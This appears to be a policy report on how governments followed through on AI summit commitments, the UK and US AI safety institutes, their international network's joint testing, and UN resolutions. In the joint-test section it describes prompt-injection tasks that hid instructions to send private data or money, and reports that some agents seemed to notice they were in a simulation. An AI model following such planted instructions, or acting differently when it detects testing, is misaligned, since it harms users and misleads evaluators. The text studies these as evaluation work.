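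Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific report, and an interim version was ready for the AI Seoul Summit. In the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers resolved to "work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk" and looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The final version came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before that summit opened. A second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

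That is enough to say the group kept its promise, but not that each signatory helped. A government could endorse the Bletchley text, nominate nobody, contribute no money and still share the credit. A shadow report on a single country would need to find out what that country contributed. The word "support" is vague enough that a small contribution would probably count.

The Seoul leaders' promise to support AI safety institutes is a similar case. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count comparable bodies in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan. Some of them, including Japan's, already existed when the leaders met, so they weren't all a result of the summit. But the leaders had promised only to support such efforts, and their governments kept that promise.

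### Testing models before release

The promise on testing is harder to judge because it needed companies to cooperate. The plan from the second day at Bletchley covered testing both before and after release. Testing before release matters most for safety because a government that finds a dangerous capability then can ask the developer to fix it or delay the release. After release, people may already be misusing it.

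No law backed the plan, and doubts about it surfaced within months. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was concerned by reports, first published by Politico, that Britain's institute could not get access to some unreleased models. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release and those it had been unable to access. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether it had tested all the models that companies had agreed to share, but got no answer.

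AISI, the British institute, gave a more positive account of its own work in 2024, but few details. It wrote that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" since the Bletchley agreement. It did not name the model there. The detailed results it released at the time came from models that were already public, which anybody could have tested without an agreement.

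According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, when the government eventually replied to the MPs, it said it was still working on access agreements with developers for testing before and after release. So the Bletchley plan had not settled the terms of access, and officials still had to negotiate them company by company.

The total number of models the UK AI Safety Institute had tested rose from 16 in its first year to over 30 by October 2025. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that one of the first 16 was from OpenAI and that the institute wanted to work with more companies. The later figure, from a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers testing both before and after release, so it doesn't show how often the institute got access before release. There is also no total for the models it asked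 for and didn't get, which is the number the MPs had wanted.

The results of the early tests are better evidence. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the ministry's annual report, write that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating frontier models before deployment. The institute could not have done this without early access to the models. By 2026 Britain was clearly testing important models before their public release.

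In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the testers. At first, Anthropic appeared to be going back on a voluntary arrangement. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had "declined to submit" the model, and that people in Britain feared Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

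Two weeks later a different explanation emerged. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico and Bloomberg, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. An American official said the policy covered every new frontier model from US companies and was meant to secure American systems before partners got access. Anthropic had said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to give more partners abroad access to the model.

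A shadow report finished on 10 September would therefore have blamed the wrong party, or at least left one out. The United States was among the ten countries that backed joint testing at Bletchley. In Seoul, its representative joined the other ministers in recognising their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of risky models developed in their countries. Asking American developers to keep a close ally's testers out is hard to reconcile with those positions.

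In the United States' defence, its own officials were testing the models, and a government test is external to the company. Bletchley also didn't give Britain a right to test first or at the same time. On that view, Washington delayed one outside evaluation to make room for another. The defence is stronger for a short delay than for Mythos 5.1, which was released before the British had seen it at all.

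On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented.

The institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. The government had told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, but in November *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps. Compulsory testing does not look close either. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for it on 6 December.

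Britain seems to have partly kept its promise. It built a capable testing body, and companies let that body examine many models early. But the access was incomplete in 2024, if the reports to MPs were right, and it failed for at least one major model in 2026. Britain did collaborate whenever it was allowed to, as it had promised, which is a reason to put more of the blame for September on Washington. But the promise was also weak, because Britain can't guarantee the result when it depends on permission.

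The same verdict may not apply to the other eight countries that backed the plan, or to the EU. Most of the public evidence is about Britain because it hosted the summit and created the first institute. Judging Italy, for example, would require evidence about what Italian officials tested or asked to test.

### The missing risk thresholds

The Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, in paragraph W3 of their statement, is the best subject for a shadow report because it includes a specific product and a date. The ministers planned to work with companies and others to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without suitable safeguards, and to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Their stated ambition was "developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

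Everyone may agree that a model should not help terrorists make a biological weapon, but a threshold has to specify how much help is too much. It could, for instance, be whether the model can guide someone with no training through a step that beginners normally fail. Without a threshold, a government and a developer can read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

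The paragraph can be split into four parts and each checked separately.

There was some collaboration. In the summer of 2024 the OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI. Many of the 27 countries belong to the OECD, so they could cite this as a start. Officials may also have discussed thresholds with companies in private. The ministers did not say how much collaboration they meant, so even modest contact would count.

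Elsewhere in the same statement, the ministers had already recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. But the plan started from these points, so they aren't evidence that the ministers carried it out. The hard part was still to come, because no one can test whether a model "meaningfully" assists someone without a way to measure it.

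**Thresholds.** Several developers have set their own thresholds under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but these don't fulfil the governments' separate commitment to set thresholds. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary at the time, distinguished the two when the summit ended. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she said companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

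The 27 countries do not appear to have published any threshold proposals before the Paris summit, jointly or in smaller groups. The Paris statement would have been the obvious place to welcome such proposals, but its signatories mentioned none. They did commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments launched there.

Later evidence also suggests that the promise was not kept. In November 2026, 21 months after the deadline, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten gaps in the British system. Britain had co-chaired the Seoul summit and had publicised the promise more than most governments. If its officials had helped to produce agreed thresholds, MPs would have had those as a starting point.

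None of this proves that nobody drafted a proposal. The committee was examining British policy, not what happened to the Seoul statement. Ministers had also written only that the proposals would be "for consideration", which does not require publication, so a paper may have circulated among a few ministries and gone no further. A careful shadow reporter would ask several of the 27 governments for any such paper and use freedom of information laws where they exist. But a government that wants credit for a private draft should provide it.

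The best candidate for a late success is the code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI that the EU published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. It lists severe risks that the most advanced models could create, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and asks developers who sign it to define levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. This is substantive work on the subject, and a generous scorer might mark the EU as having partly complied, five months late. But the code leaves those decisions to the companies. It also implements the EU's own AI law, which would have applied to the same developers without the Seoul summit, and it is not a proposal from the 27.

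### Is an ambition a promise?

A government disputing the verdict would probably point out that ministers stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so they could fall short of it without breaking a promise.

The objection is partly right. Diplomats choose such words carefully, and some of the 27 may have signed only because the wording was not firm. It would be unfair to hold Rwanda to a firm deadline that it had deliberately avoided. Shadow reports also lose credibility if they overstate what a government promised in order to say it broke the promise.

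The word "ambition" applies only to the date by which proposals were to be ready. The ministers also wrote that they "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds and define capabilities. Calling the date an ambition would be a good defence if the thresholds had arrived six months late. It is a much weaker one after two and a half years with no agreed thresholds, because the ministers have missed the date and also failed to complete the plan.

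An ambition can also be tested, though more by effort than by result. A government that held meetings and commissioned drafts would have acted in line with its words even if it lost the argument, unlike one that dropped the subject after the summit. This test is more lenient than a simple pass or fail, but it shifts the burden of evidence to governments, since only they know how hard they tried.

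In its press release at the time, Britain called the plan a "new commitment" in the headline. It announced that nations had "signed up to developing proposals" and were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. Further down, it used the more cautious word "ambition". A government that publicly takes credit for a commitment cannot easily call it an aspiration after the deadline has passed. This counts heavily against Britain, but less against Chile or the Philippines, which did not write the press release.

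The verdict therefore depends on whose promise is being judged. For the ministers as a group, it is "not kept", because the joint product does not appear to exist. Britain's verdict is also "not kept", with more confidence. The EU's could be "partly kept" on a generous reading. For most of the other countries, public sources don't show whether they tried and were let down by the rest or never tried.

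The same ministers hoped to have both the thresholds and the scientific report before Paris. The report had a named chair, a staff, a panel of experts and an interim version that people could read. The 27 countries behind the thresholds had nobody in charge of them. Politics also got in the way. The Conservative government that had led the effort in Britain lost an election six weeks after Seoul, and the United States changed presidents three weeks before Paris. France, as host, gave its summit a much wider agenda than safety. Because no office was responsible for the plan, everybody forgot it once a few governments were distracted.

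### Paris

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States did not. The text mostly recorded work that was already under way, so many of its sentences were true when it was signed but are hard to follow up.

The clearest promise was the reaffirmed commitment to start the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Both now exist, so the promise counts as kept. The Paris signatories share the credit, because governments had already agreed to the idea in the Global Digital Compact the year before, and countries that did not sign in Paris also took part in the UN decision.

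The best-known initiative from the Paris summit was Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies that funds AI in the public interest. It began with pledges of $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. The signatories of the summit statement wrote that its founding members "have launched" the initiative, so they were not promising to launch it. They also did not mention these sums or commit each country to pay a share. If Current AI fell short of $2.5 billion, it would be fair to criticize its backers, but the shortfall would not show that Chile or Norway had broken a promise made in Paris unless that country had separately pledged money.

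To check whether donors paid what they pledged, someone would have to get each pledge in writing and compare it with the initiative's accounts. They should count government money separately from foundation and company money, since a large foundation gift could otherwise hide a government's failure to pay.

An energy initiative was easier to follow. Signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy data, and the agency opened one in April 2025. Here too, governments had "welcomed" something another body was going to do, so the opening is better evidence of the agency's follow-through than of theirs.

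Nobody could show that a country had broken the promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information. Every government does something about misinformation, if only by running a media literacy campaign or holding a conference, and the signatories set no starting level to compare against. A researcher could still write a useful account of what France or India has done about deepfakes, but it would be a policy review and wouldn't establish whether either country had kept its promise.

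### New Delhi

The New Delhi Declaration has far more endorsers than the Seoul statement but contains far fewer commitments that a government could fail to keep. "Impossible to check" is a more honest label for its 92 endorsers than "fully compliant". Endorsing the text was enough to "take note of" its voluntary charters, so calling them all compliant would be accurate in a narrow sense but uninformative.

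Tracking the projects the declaration refers to would be more productive. A researcher can check whether a platform for sharing AI tools is open to users, count the tools on it, and see which governments contributed them. A researcher can also read a playbook and compare it with a labour ministry's training schemes. These checks would show whether the summit led to anything, but they would mostly assess India and whoever else runs the projects, because the other endorsers did not promise to build or use them.

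A shadow reporter might make more progress by asking a single government what it intended when it signed. If a minister told parliament that joining a New Delhi charter would lead to a national programme, that statement would be a better basis for a report than the declaration, because the government would have made a specific promise to its own voters, who can ask about it.

### The Paris Call

In November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris outside the summit series, with many participants joining by video. A group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Paris Call returns to several subjects from Bletchley and Seoul, so it may show whether governments have learned to write promises that others can check.

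Governments have kept some of their promises. For a shadow reporter, the most useful commitment is the one on publication. In Government.nl's version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format" and to create a shared public repository. Anyone will be able to check online whether the repository exists. If the signatories fill it, British MPs could also use it to find out which models the institute had tested and what it found, as they asked in 2024.

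Policymakers also "commit to offer" whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This is clearly a promise by governments, not companies, and researchers can check it country by country. Nine days after the meeting, Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed insufficient protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identified, which gives reporters a baseline for checking a year later what has changed.

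Other parts are as vague as before. The signatories are committed to "establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, but they chose no body to write it. They recognise the value of better incident reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which a single meeting would satisfy. The developers' commitment to support independent evaluation would be hard to break, because a single sentence qualifies it with both "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

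The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards covers only standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Where a country has few of these for frontier AI, its companies have little to comply with. The British committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, so for now the promise requires less in Britain than its wording suggests.

The main step backwards is the absence of deadlines. In Paris, governments used verbs such as "commit" and "agree", which are stronger than the one ministers used in Seoul, but they set no dates, whereas the ministers had set a clear one. If a repository still does not exist in 2028, no deadline will have been missed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that there are no shared risk limits either, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.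 The signatories named the companies' Seoul commitments among the work they were building on, but did not mention the ministers' own plan for thresholds, although five of the governments on the Dutch list had joined it: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

Coverage is also narrow. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary took part in the discussions, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The two most important countries hosting leading developers of frontier models have therefore made no commitments in this text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so reviewers can compare their conduct with the text, though not the US government's.

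The Canadian and Dutch governments' copies of the same declaration list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It describes the declaration as still open to new endorsements. The Dutch copy, posted the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Japanese company Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither copy explains why.

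The wording also differs between copies. In the Canadian copy, participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch copy adds "and verification". Earlier promises lacked verification, and somebody evidently thought the word worth inserting or removing, though one word in a preamble will not change what governments do. Saving a dated copy of the text and the list now would help anyone planning to monitor the Call if a government later disputes which version it joined.

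It is too early to judge a declaration signed in November 2026. The signatories set no date for a review, so outsiders will have to choose one. The 2027 Geneva summit would be a sensible time for a first check on the repository and the whistleblower channels, because most of the same governments will probably be there to answer questions. The common framework may need longer. Announcing the dates and tests in advance would at least prevent governments from objecting that reporters set the deadlines afterwards.

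## Have the AI safety institutes done what they were set up to do?

Britain's institute has done most of what its founders described, though only with the models companies let it see. The American institute is harder to judge because the government gave it a different job in 2025. An international network of these two and eight similar bodies has run three joint tests and agreed on a first guide to good testing. Outsiders can't tell how much its members share with each other about the most dangerous models.

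### The founding texts

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three tasks: to test advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to help governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information. The aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

Ministers also said that the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and has no responsibility for decisions to release one. A shadow report could therefore fault it for missing a dangerous capability or keeping quiet about one, but not for failing to stop a release. Companies had pledged to give the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, priority access to their systems, but the government said only that it would "seek" the same for the institute.

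President Biden had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, launch an AI Safety Institute. The institute's strategic vision of May 2024 set three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support cooperation between institutions. The commerce secretary announced a plan for a global network of institutes at the same time, according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*.

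The Seoul summit opened the same day, and leaders there endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Ten countries and the EU said they would take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests together, so a government that did only one of them has not broken its word. A shadow report can more easily use the signatories' stated intention to "report progress" and their "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

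The network began work in November 2024, but its membership differs slightly from the list of countries that signed the Seoul Statement. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, Germany and Italy signed but were not in the network at its launch, while Kenya joined without having signed. Anyone tracking the Statement would need to check what Germany and Italy have done outside the network, and could hold Kenya only to what it agreed to as a member.

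### New names and new purposes

On 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

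People disagreed about whether this was a new purpose or only a new label. AI Now thought the government was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security, and pointed to the institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told reporters that it had focused on security from the start (Raywood).

The 2023 paper supports Hogarth on most of this. It put both safety and security within the institute's scope and named four areas for early testing: misuse by malicious people, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Three of the four are clearly still part of the institute's work. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, the minister listed cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous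 systems among the institute's subjects (Lloyd, 2025, *AI Security Institute*).

The institute's work on harm to society has shrunk. In 2023 this area covered discrimination, biased outputs, psychological effects and damage to democracy, none of which Kyle mentioned when he explained the name. The institute has not dropped the subject altogether, since it still features a large study of how AI models persuade people, which was also on the 2023 list.

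The American change went further. In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job is now to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) adds that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, seven months before the institute was given that name.

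The network changed its name in December 2025. It launched with three priorities, which ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists as synthetic content, testing foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced AI. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes a "re-focus" on the science of measurement and does not mention synthetic content or risk assessments. The United States was the network's first chair, and Britain later became its coordinator.

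| Body | First name and purpose | Present name and purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, November 2023: test advanced AI, research safety, share information | AI Security Institute, February 2025: much the same work, with more weight on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, launched under President Biden: advance the science and practice of AI safety | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025: measure and improve security, help industry write voluntary standards |
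| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes, November 2024: synthetic content, model testing, risk assessment | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, December 2025: the science of measuring and evaluating AI |

When an institute's purposes have changed, the fairest course is to judge each task up to the date when a minister withdrew it, and then to record it as "withdrawn", with the minister's name and the reason given. British work on discrimination would then be recorded as largely withdrawn. Judging an institute only by its old purposes would mark it down for dropping work that an elected government told it to drop, while using only the new ones would let any government erase a failure by changing a mandate.

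Promises to other countries should be judged more strictly. Lutnick could rewrite an American agency's instructions on his own authority, but the United States made the Seoul Statement jointly with ten other signatories. Until Washington says it no longer stands by the text, it is reasonable to keep judging it on what it signed. The same goes for Britain, whose 2023 paper said governments had agreed at Bletchley to share test results with other countries.

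### The British record

Testing is the best documented of the AI Security Institute's three tasks, and some of the results are directly useful to ministers. In a recent evaluation of how well models carry out cyber-attacks, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anybody can download and run, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare between a closed model acquiring a dangerous skill and criminals being able to download a model that has it.

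The institute has also done the research it was asked to do. It published its persuasion study in *Science*, wrote testing software that other governments use, and developed a statistical method for working out which features of a test affect the score. It has extended its research partnership with Google DeepMind, which gives it expertise but also ties it to a company whose models it tests. In the 2023 paper, ministers promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" but also proposed that companies second staff to the institute.

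Its work on exchanging information is harder to see because much of it happens in private. A public example came on 29 November 2026, when the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the four-page letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute believed that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. The letter fits ministers' 2023 aim of having an early warning system.

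In a 2023 paper, the British government said it would repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute showed that it still needed the money, but the paper did not give the annual sum. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an "additional £120 million" for the institute in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years it would cover. Britain has plainly not left the institute short of money, but these two documents are not enough to work out whether it got the promised amount each year.

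The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal independence from ministers. It began inside the science ministry, and in July 2026 a minister told Parliament that it would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. That September, its vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

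Being close to the prime minister may help the institute be heard. November's letter reached him and the public within two days, although it was uncomfortable reading for a government that wants faster adoption of AI. That closeness will become a risk when the institute's findings contradict a policy the prime minister's office has just announced. No statute protects the institute's director or obliges the government to publish its findings.

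### The American record, and some others

The American institute moved quickly under its first mandate. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. It also chaired the new network and co-led the network's first joint test.

It then largely left the joint testing to others. The United States is not among the nine members credited with the second exercise, whose report came out in June 2025, or among those credited with the third. The change of president in January is a likelier cause than the new mandate, which can't fully explain the absence because Lutnick issued it in June, after the testing for the second exercise had ended. No official has given a reason.

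CAISI has done work that fits its second mandate. It hosted the network's meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and published draft guidance on automated testing for public comment. The other members used its version of a set of hacking tasks in their third test. By September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to test every new frontier model before any ally did, so CAISI had become more important to its own government while cooperating less with others. A fair scorer would record that the United States changed the mandate and carried out at least part of the new one, and would assess the Seoul Statement separately.

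The institutes' legal powers vary. Britain and the United States have relied on agreements with developers, while the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is backed by the EU's AI Act. The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models and lets the Commission evaluate those models itself. The Office is the only member of the network where a developer that refuses to cooperate could face legal as well as political problems.

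Kenya is at the other end of the scale. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), its institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. It may be able to design a good test but need somebody else to run it. Canada, a much richer country, has a similar record in the joint tests, for reasons that are not public.

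### Three joint tests

The first joint test took place in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore each ran Meta's public model Llama 3.1 405B on three existing sets of questions to see whether they would get the same results. They knew that some of the questions were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that Singapore first scored a model at 89.9 per cent on school mathematics, while the American team scored it at 96.4. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to small differences in how their software read the model's answers and how much text the model was allowed to write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American team scored the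 model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, mostly because the Americans had put more effort into their instructions to the model.

This matters for any future limit on what a model may do. If governments had agreed on a limit of 80 for some dangerous skill, and their scores had differed in the same way, the US would have reported that the model was over the limit, while the UK would have reported that it was well under. Governments that want shared risk thresholds therefore need shared methods first, and the pilot was a sensible start.

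The second exercise tested conversations in several languages. The third, the last the network has published, dealt with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on cybersecurity.

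For the first strand, the teams collected 158 tasks, mostly from public sources, and translated them into eight languages besides English. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. A third group was ambiguous, such as a request to email a person whose name matched several contacts. The tools were simulated, so nothing could leak. Singapore ran two models through the tasks, two other models judged the results, and human annotators checked their judgments.

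The larger model passed between about 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. In the earlier conversation test, scores in some categories had reached about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the two exercises directly, but think agents are probably harder to make safe.

Some failures weren't dangerous, because on the ambiguous tasks an agent failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't get the tools to work. About 30 per cent of innocent tasks in English went wrong in execution. So the larger model, whose average pass rate was 46 per cent, didn't necessarily do harm in the other 54 per cent of cases. Several agents also seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, so their behaviour is a poorer guide to what they would do outside one.

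The judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks in one case and 23 to 41 per cent in the other, which is a concern for anyone who wants to automate this work. They were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one task, an agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges considered the request harmless. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

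In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Raising the randomness setting made one model clearly worse and left the other unaffected, so a team that tested at only one level of randomness could have misjudged how the two compared.

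### Who does the work, and who sees the results

Adan and colleagues used the published reports of all three exercises to code what each of the ten members did. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran theirs in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs.

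Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. It checked and analysed Kiswahili answers in the second, and in the third it also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools to go with them. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them by its own methods. The Hindi and Telugu results, which were among the least reliable, came from an exercise with no Indian member. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of labour caused the scoring errors. They also accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen their roles, and that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's.

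The joint tests are good evidence that the signatories of the Seoul Statement created tests together. In the pilot, three governments also shared their code and logs with each other and found a mistake. In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July they completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's real ability, and keep proper logs.

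All of this is about method, but the Statement also mentioned sharing information about the models themselves, and the public record of that has become thinner. The pilot's model was named, but the six in the third exercise appear only as "Model A" to "Model F". A reader learns that one of them helped with fraud but can't avoid that product or ask its developer for an explanation. In February 2026 the members agreed that other people should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but nobody outside the network can repeat the third exercise.

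Members may exchange much more in private, which the Statement allows for with the words "as appropriate". But the White House's demand to test new models before its allies did was hard to reconcile with a text founded on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". The network has reported on its meetings and methods, but it has never published an account of what each signatory has done under the Statement. A tracker could therefore score the intention to "report progress" as partly fulfilled at best.

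### Who checks the institutes

Parliamentary committees have done most of the checking in Britain. In 2024 the Commons science committee asked for a list of the models the institute had tested and those it had been refused access to. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee told the institute's director that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date eventually offered fell when MPs would be away (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He called it "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay matters because the institute answers to Parliament only through ministers and hearings like this one, though an overworked office may simply have mislaid an email.

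Before the Paris summit, Brookings argued that the network of institutes needed agreed risk thresholds and agreed testing standards to make AI safer. Two years later, the network has made progress on testing standards. Adan and colleagues have come closest to auditing the network, but they worked from published documents and assessed how members divided the work, not how good the tests were. Journalists have begun to ask broader questions. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, reported that the institute was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

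No national audit office appears to have published a study of any of these bodies. That is a pity, because state auditors can usually read confidential files. An auditor could compare the models an institute asked for with those it received, and publish the totals without revealing how any test works.

### The case for secrecy

The institutes have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how testers got a model to explain a nerve agent would help others do the same. Published test questions can also end up in the data used to train later models, which then score well because that data included the answers. British ministers argued in 2023 that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the work draws on very sensitive knowledge.

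Another argument for some secrecy is that institutes need it to keep companies' cooperation and see their models in time. A British minister told Parliament in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). An institute without legal powers has to keep that respect, and a developer would probably stop sending its unfinished model if it expected to read about it in the newspapers.

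Canada's institute has proposed a compromise, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the proposal, evaluators would be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, and withhold only sensitive details such as weapons-related data and ways around a model's safeguards. The network had listed what to share as an unresolved question in February, and one member's essay does not commit the other nine.

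If the members adopted the Canadian approach, they could publish much more than they do. The name of a model, the date an institute received it, the number of days it had for testing and the types of risk it examined would not help anyone build a weapon. An institute could release these details once the model was on sale, when the developer no longer had a launch to protect. Refused requests are more sensitive, because naming a company might end its cooperation, but an institute could publish a yearly total without naming anyone. MPs asked for most of this information in 2024, and the need to protect security doesn't explain why they still lack it, though it does explain why they can't have the test questions.

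## What has followed from the UN's resolutions on AI?

The UN has done most of what the General Assembly told it to do about AI. It appointed the Scientific Panel, which published its first report within about five months, and it held the first Global Dialogue on schedule. It has not raised the money it wanted for poorer countries. A $3 billion fund that Secretary-General António Guterres called for in February 2026 was still a proposal in November. Nobody knows how far member states have followed the Assembly's requests, because few of them can be checked by an outsider.

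### What the Assembly asked for, and of whom

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, from March 2024, is mostly a list of things for governments to encourage. It names 17 ways to promote trustworthy AI, including testing systems before release, labelling AI-generated content and raising public awareness. States were to do this "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities, so a government could claim to have responded after holding a single seminar on AI literacy.

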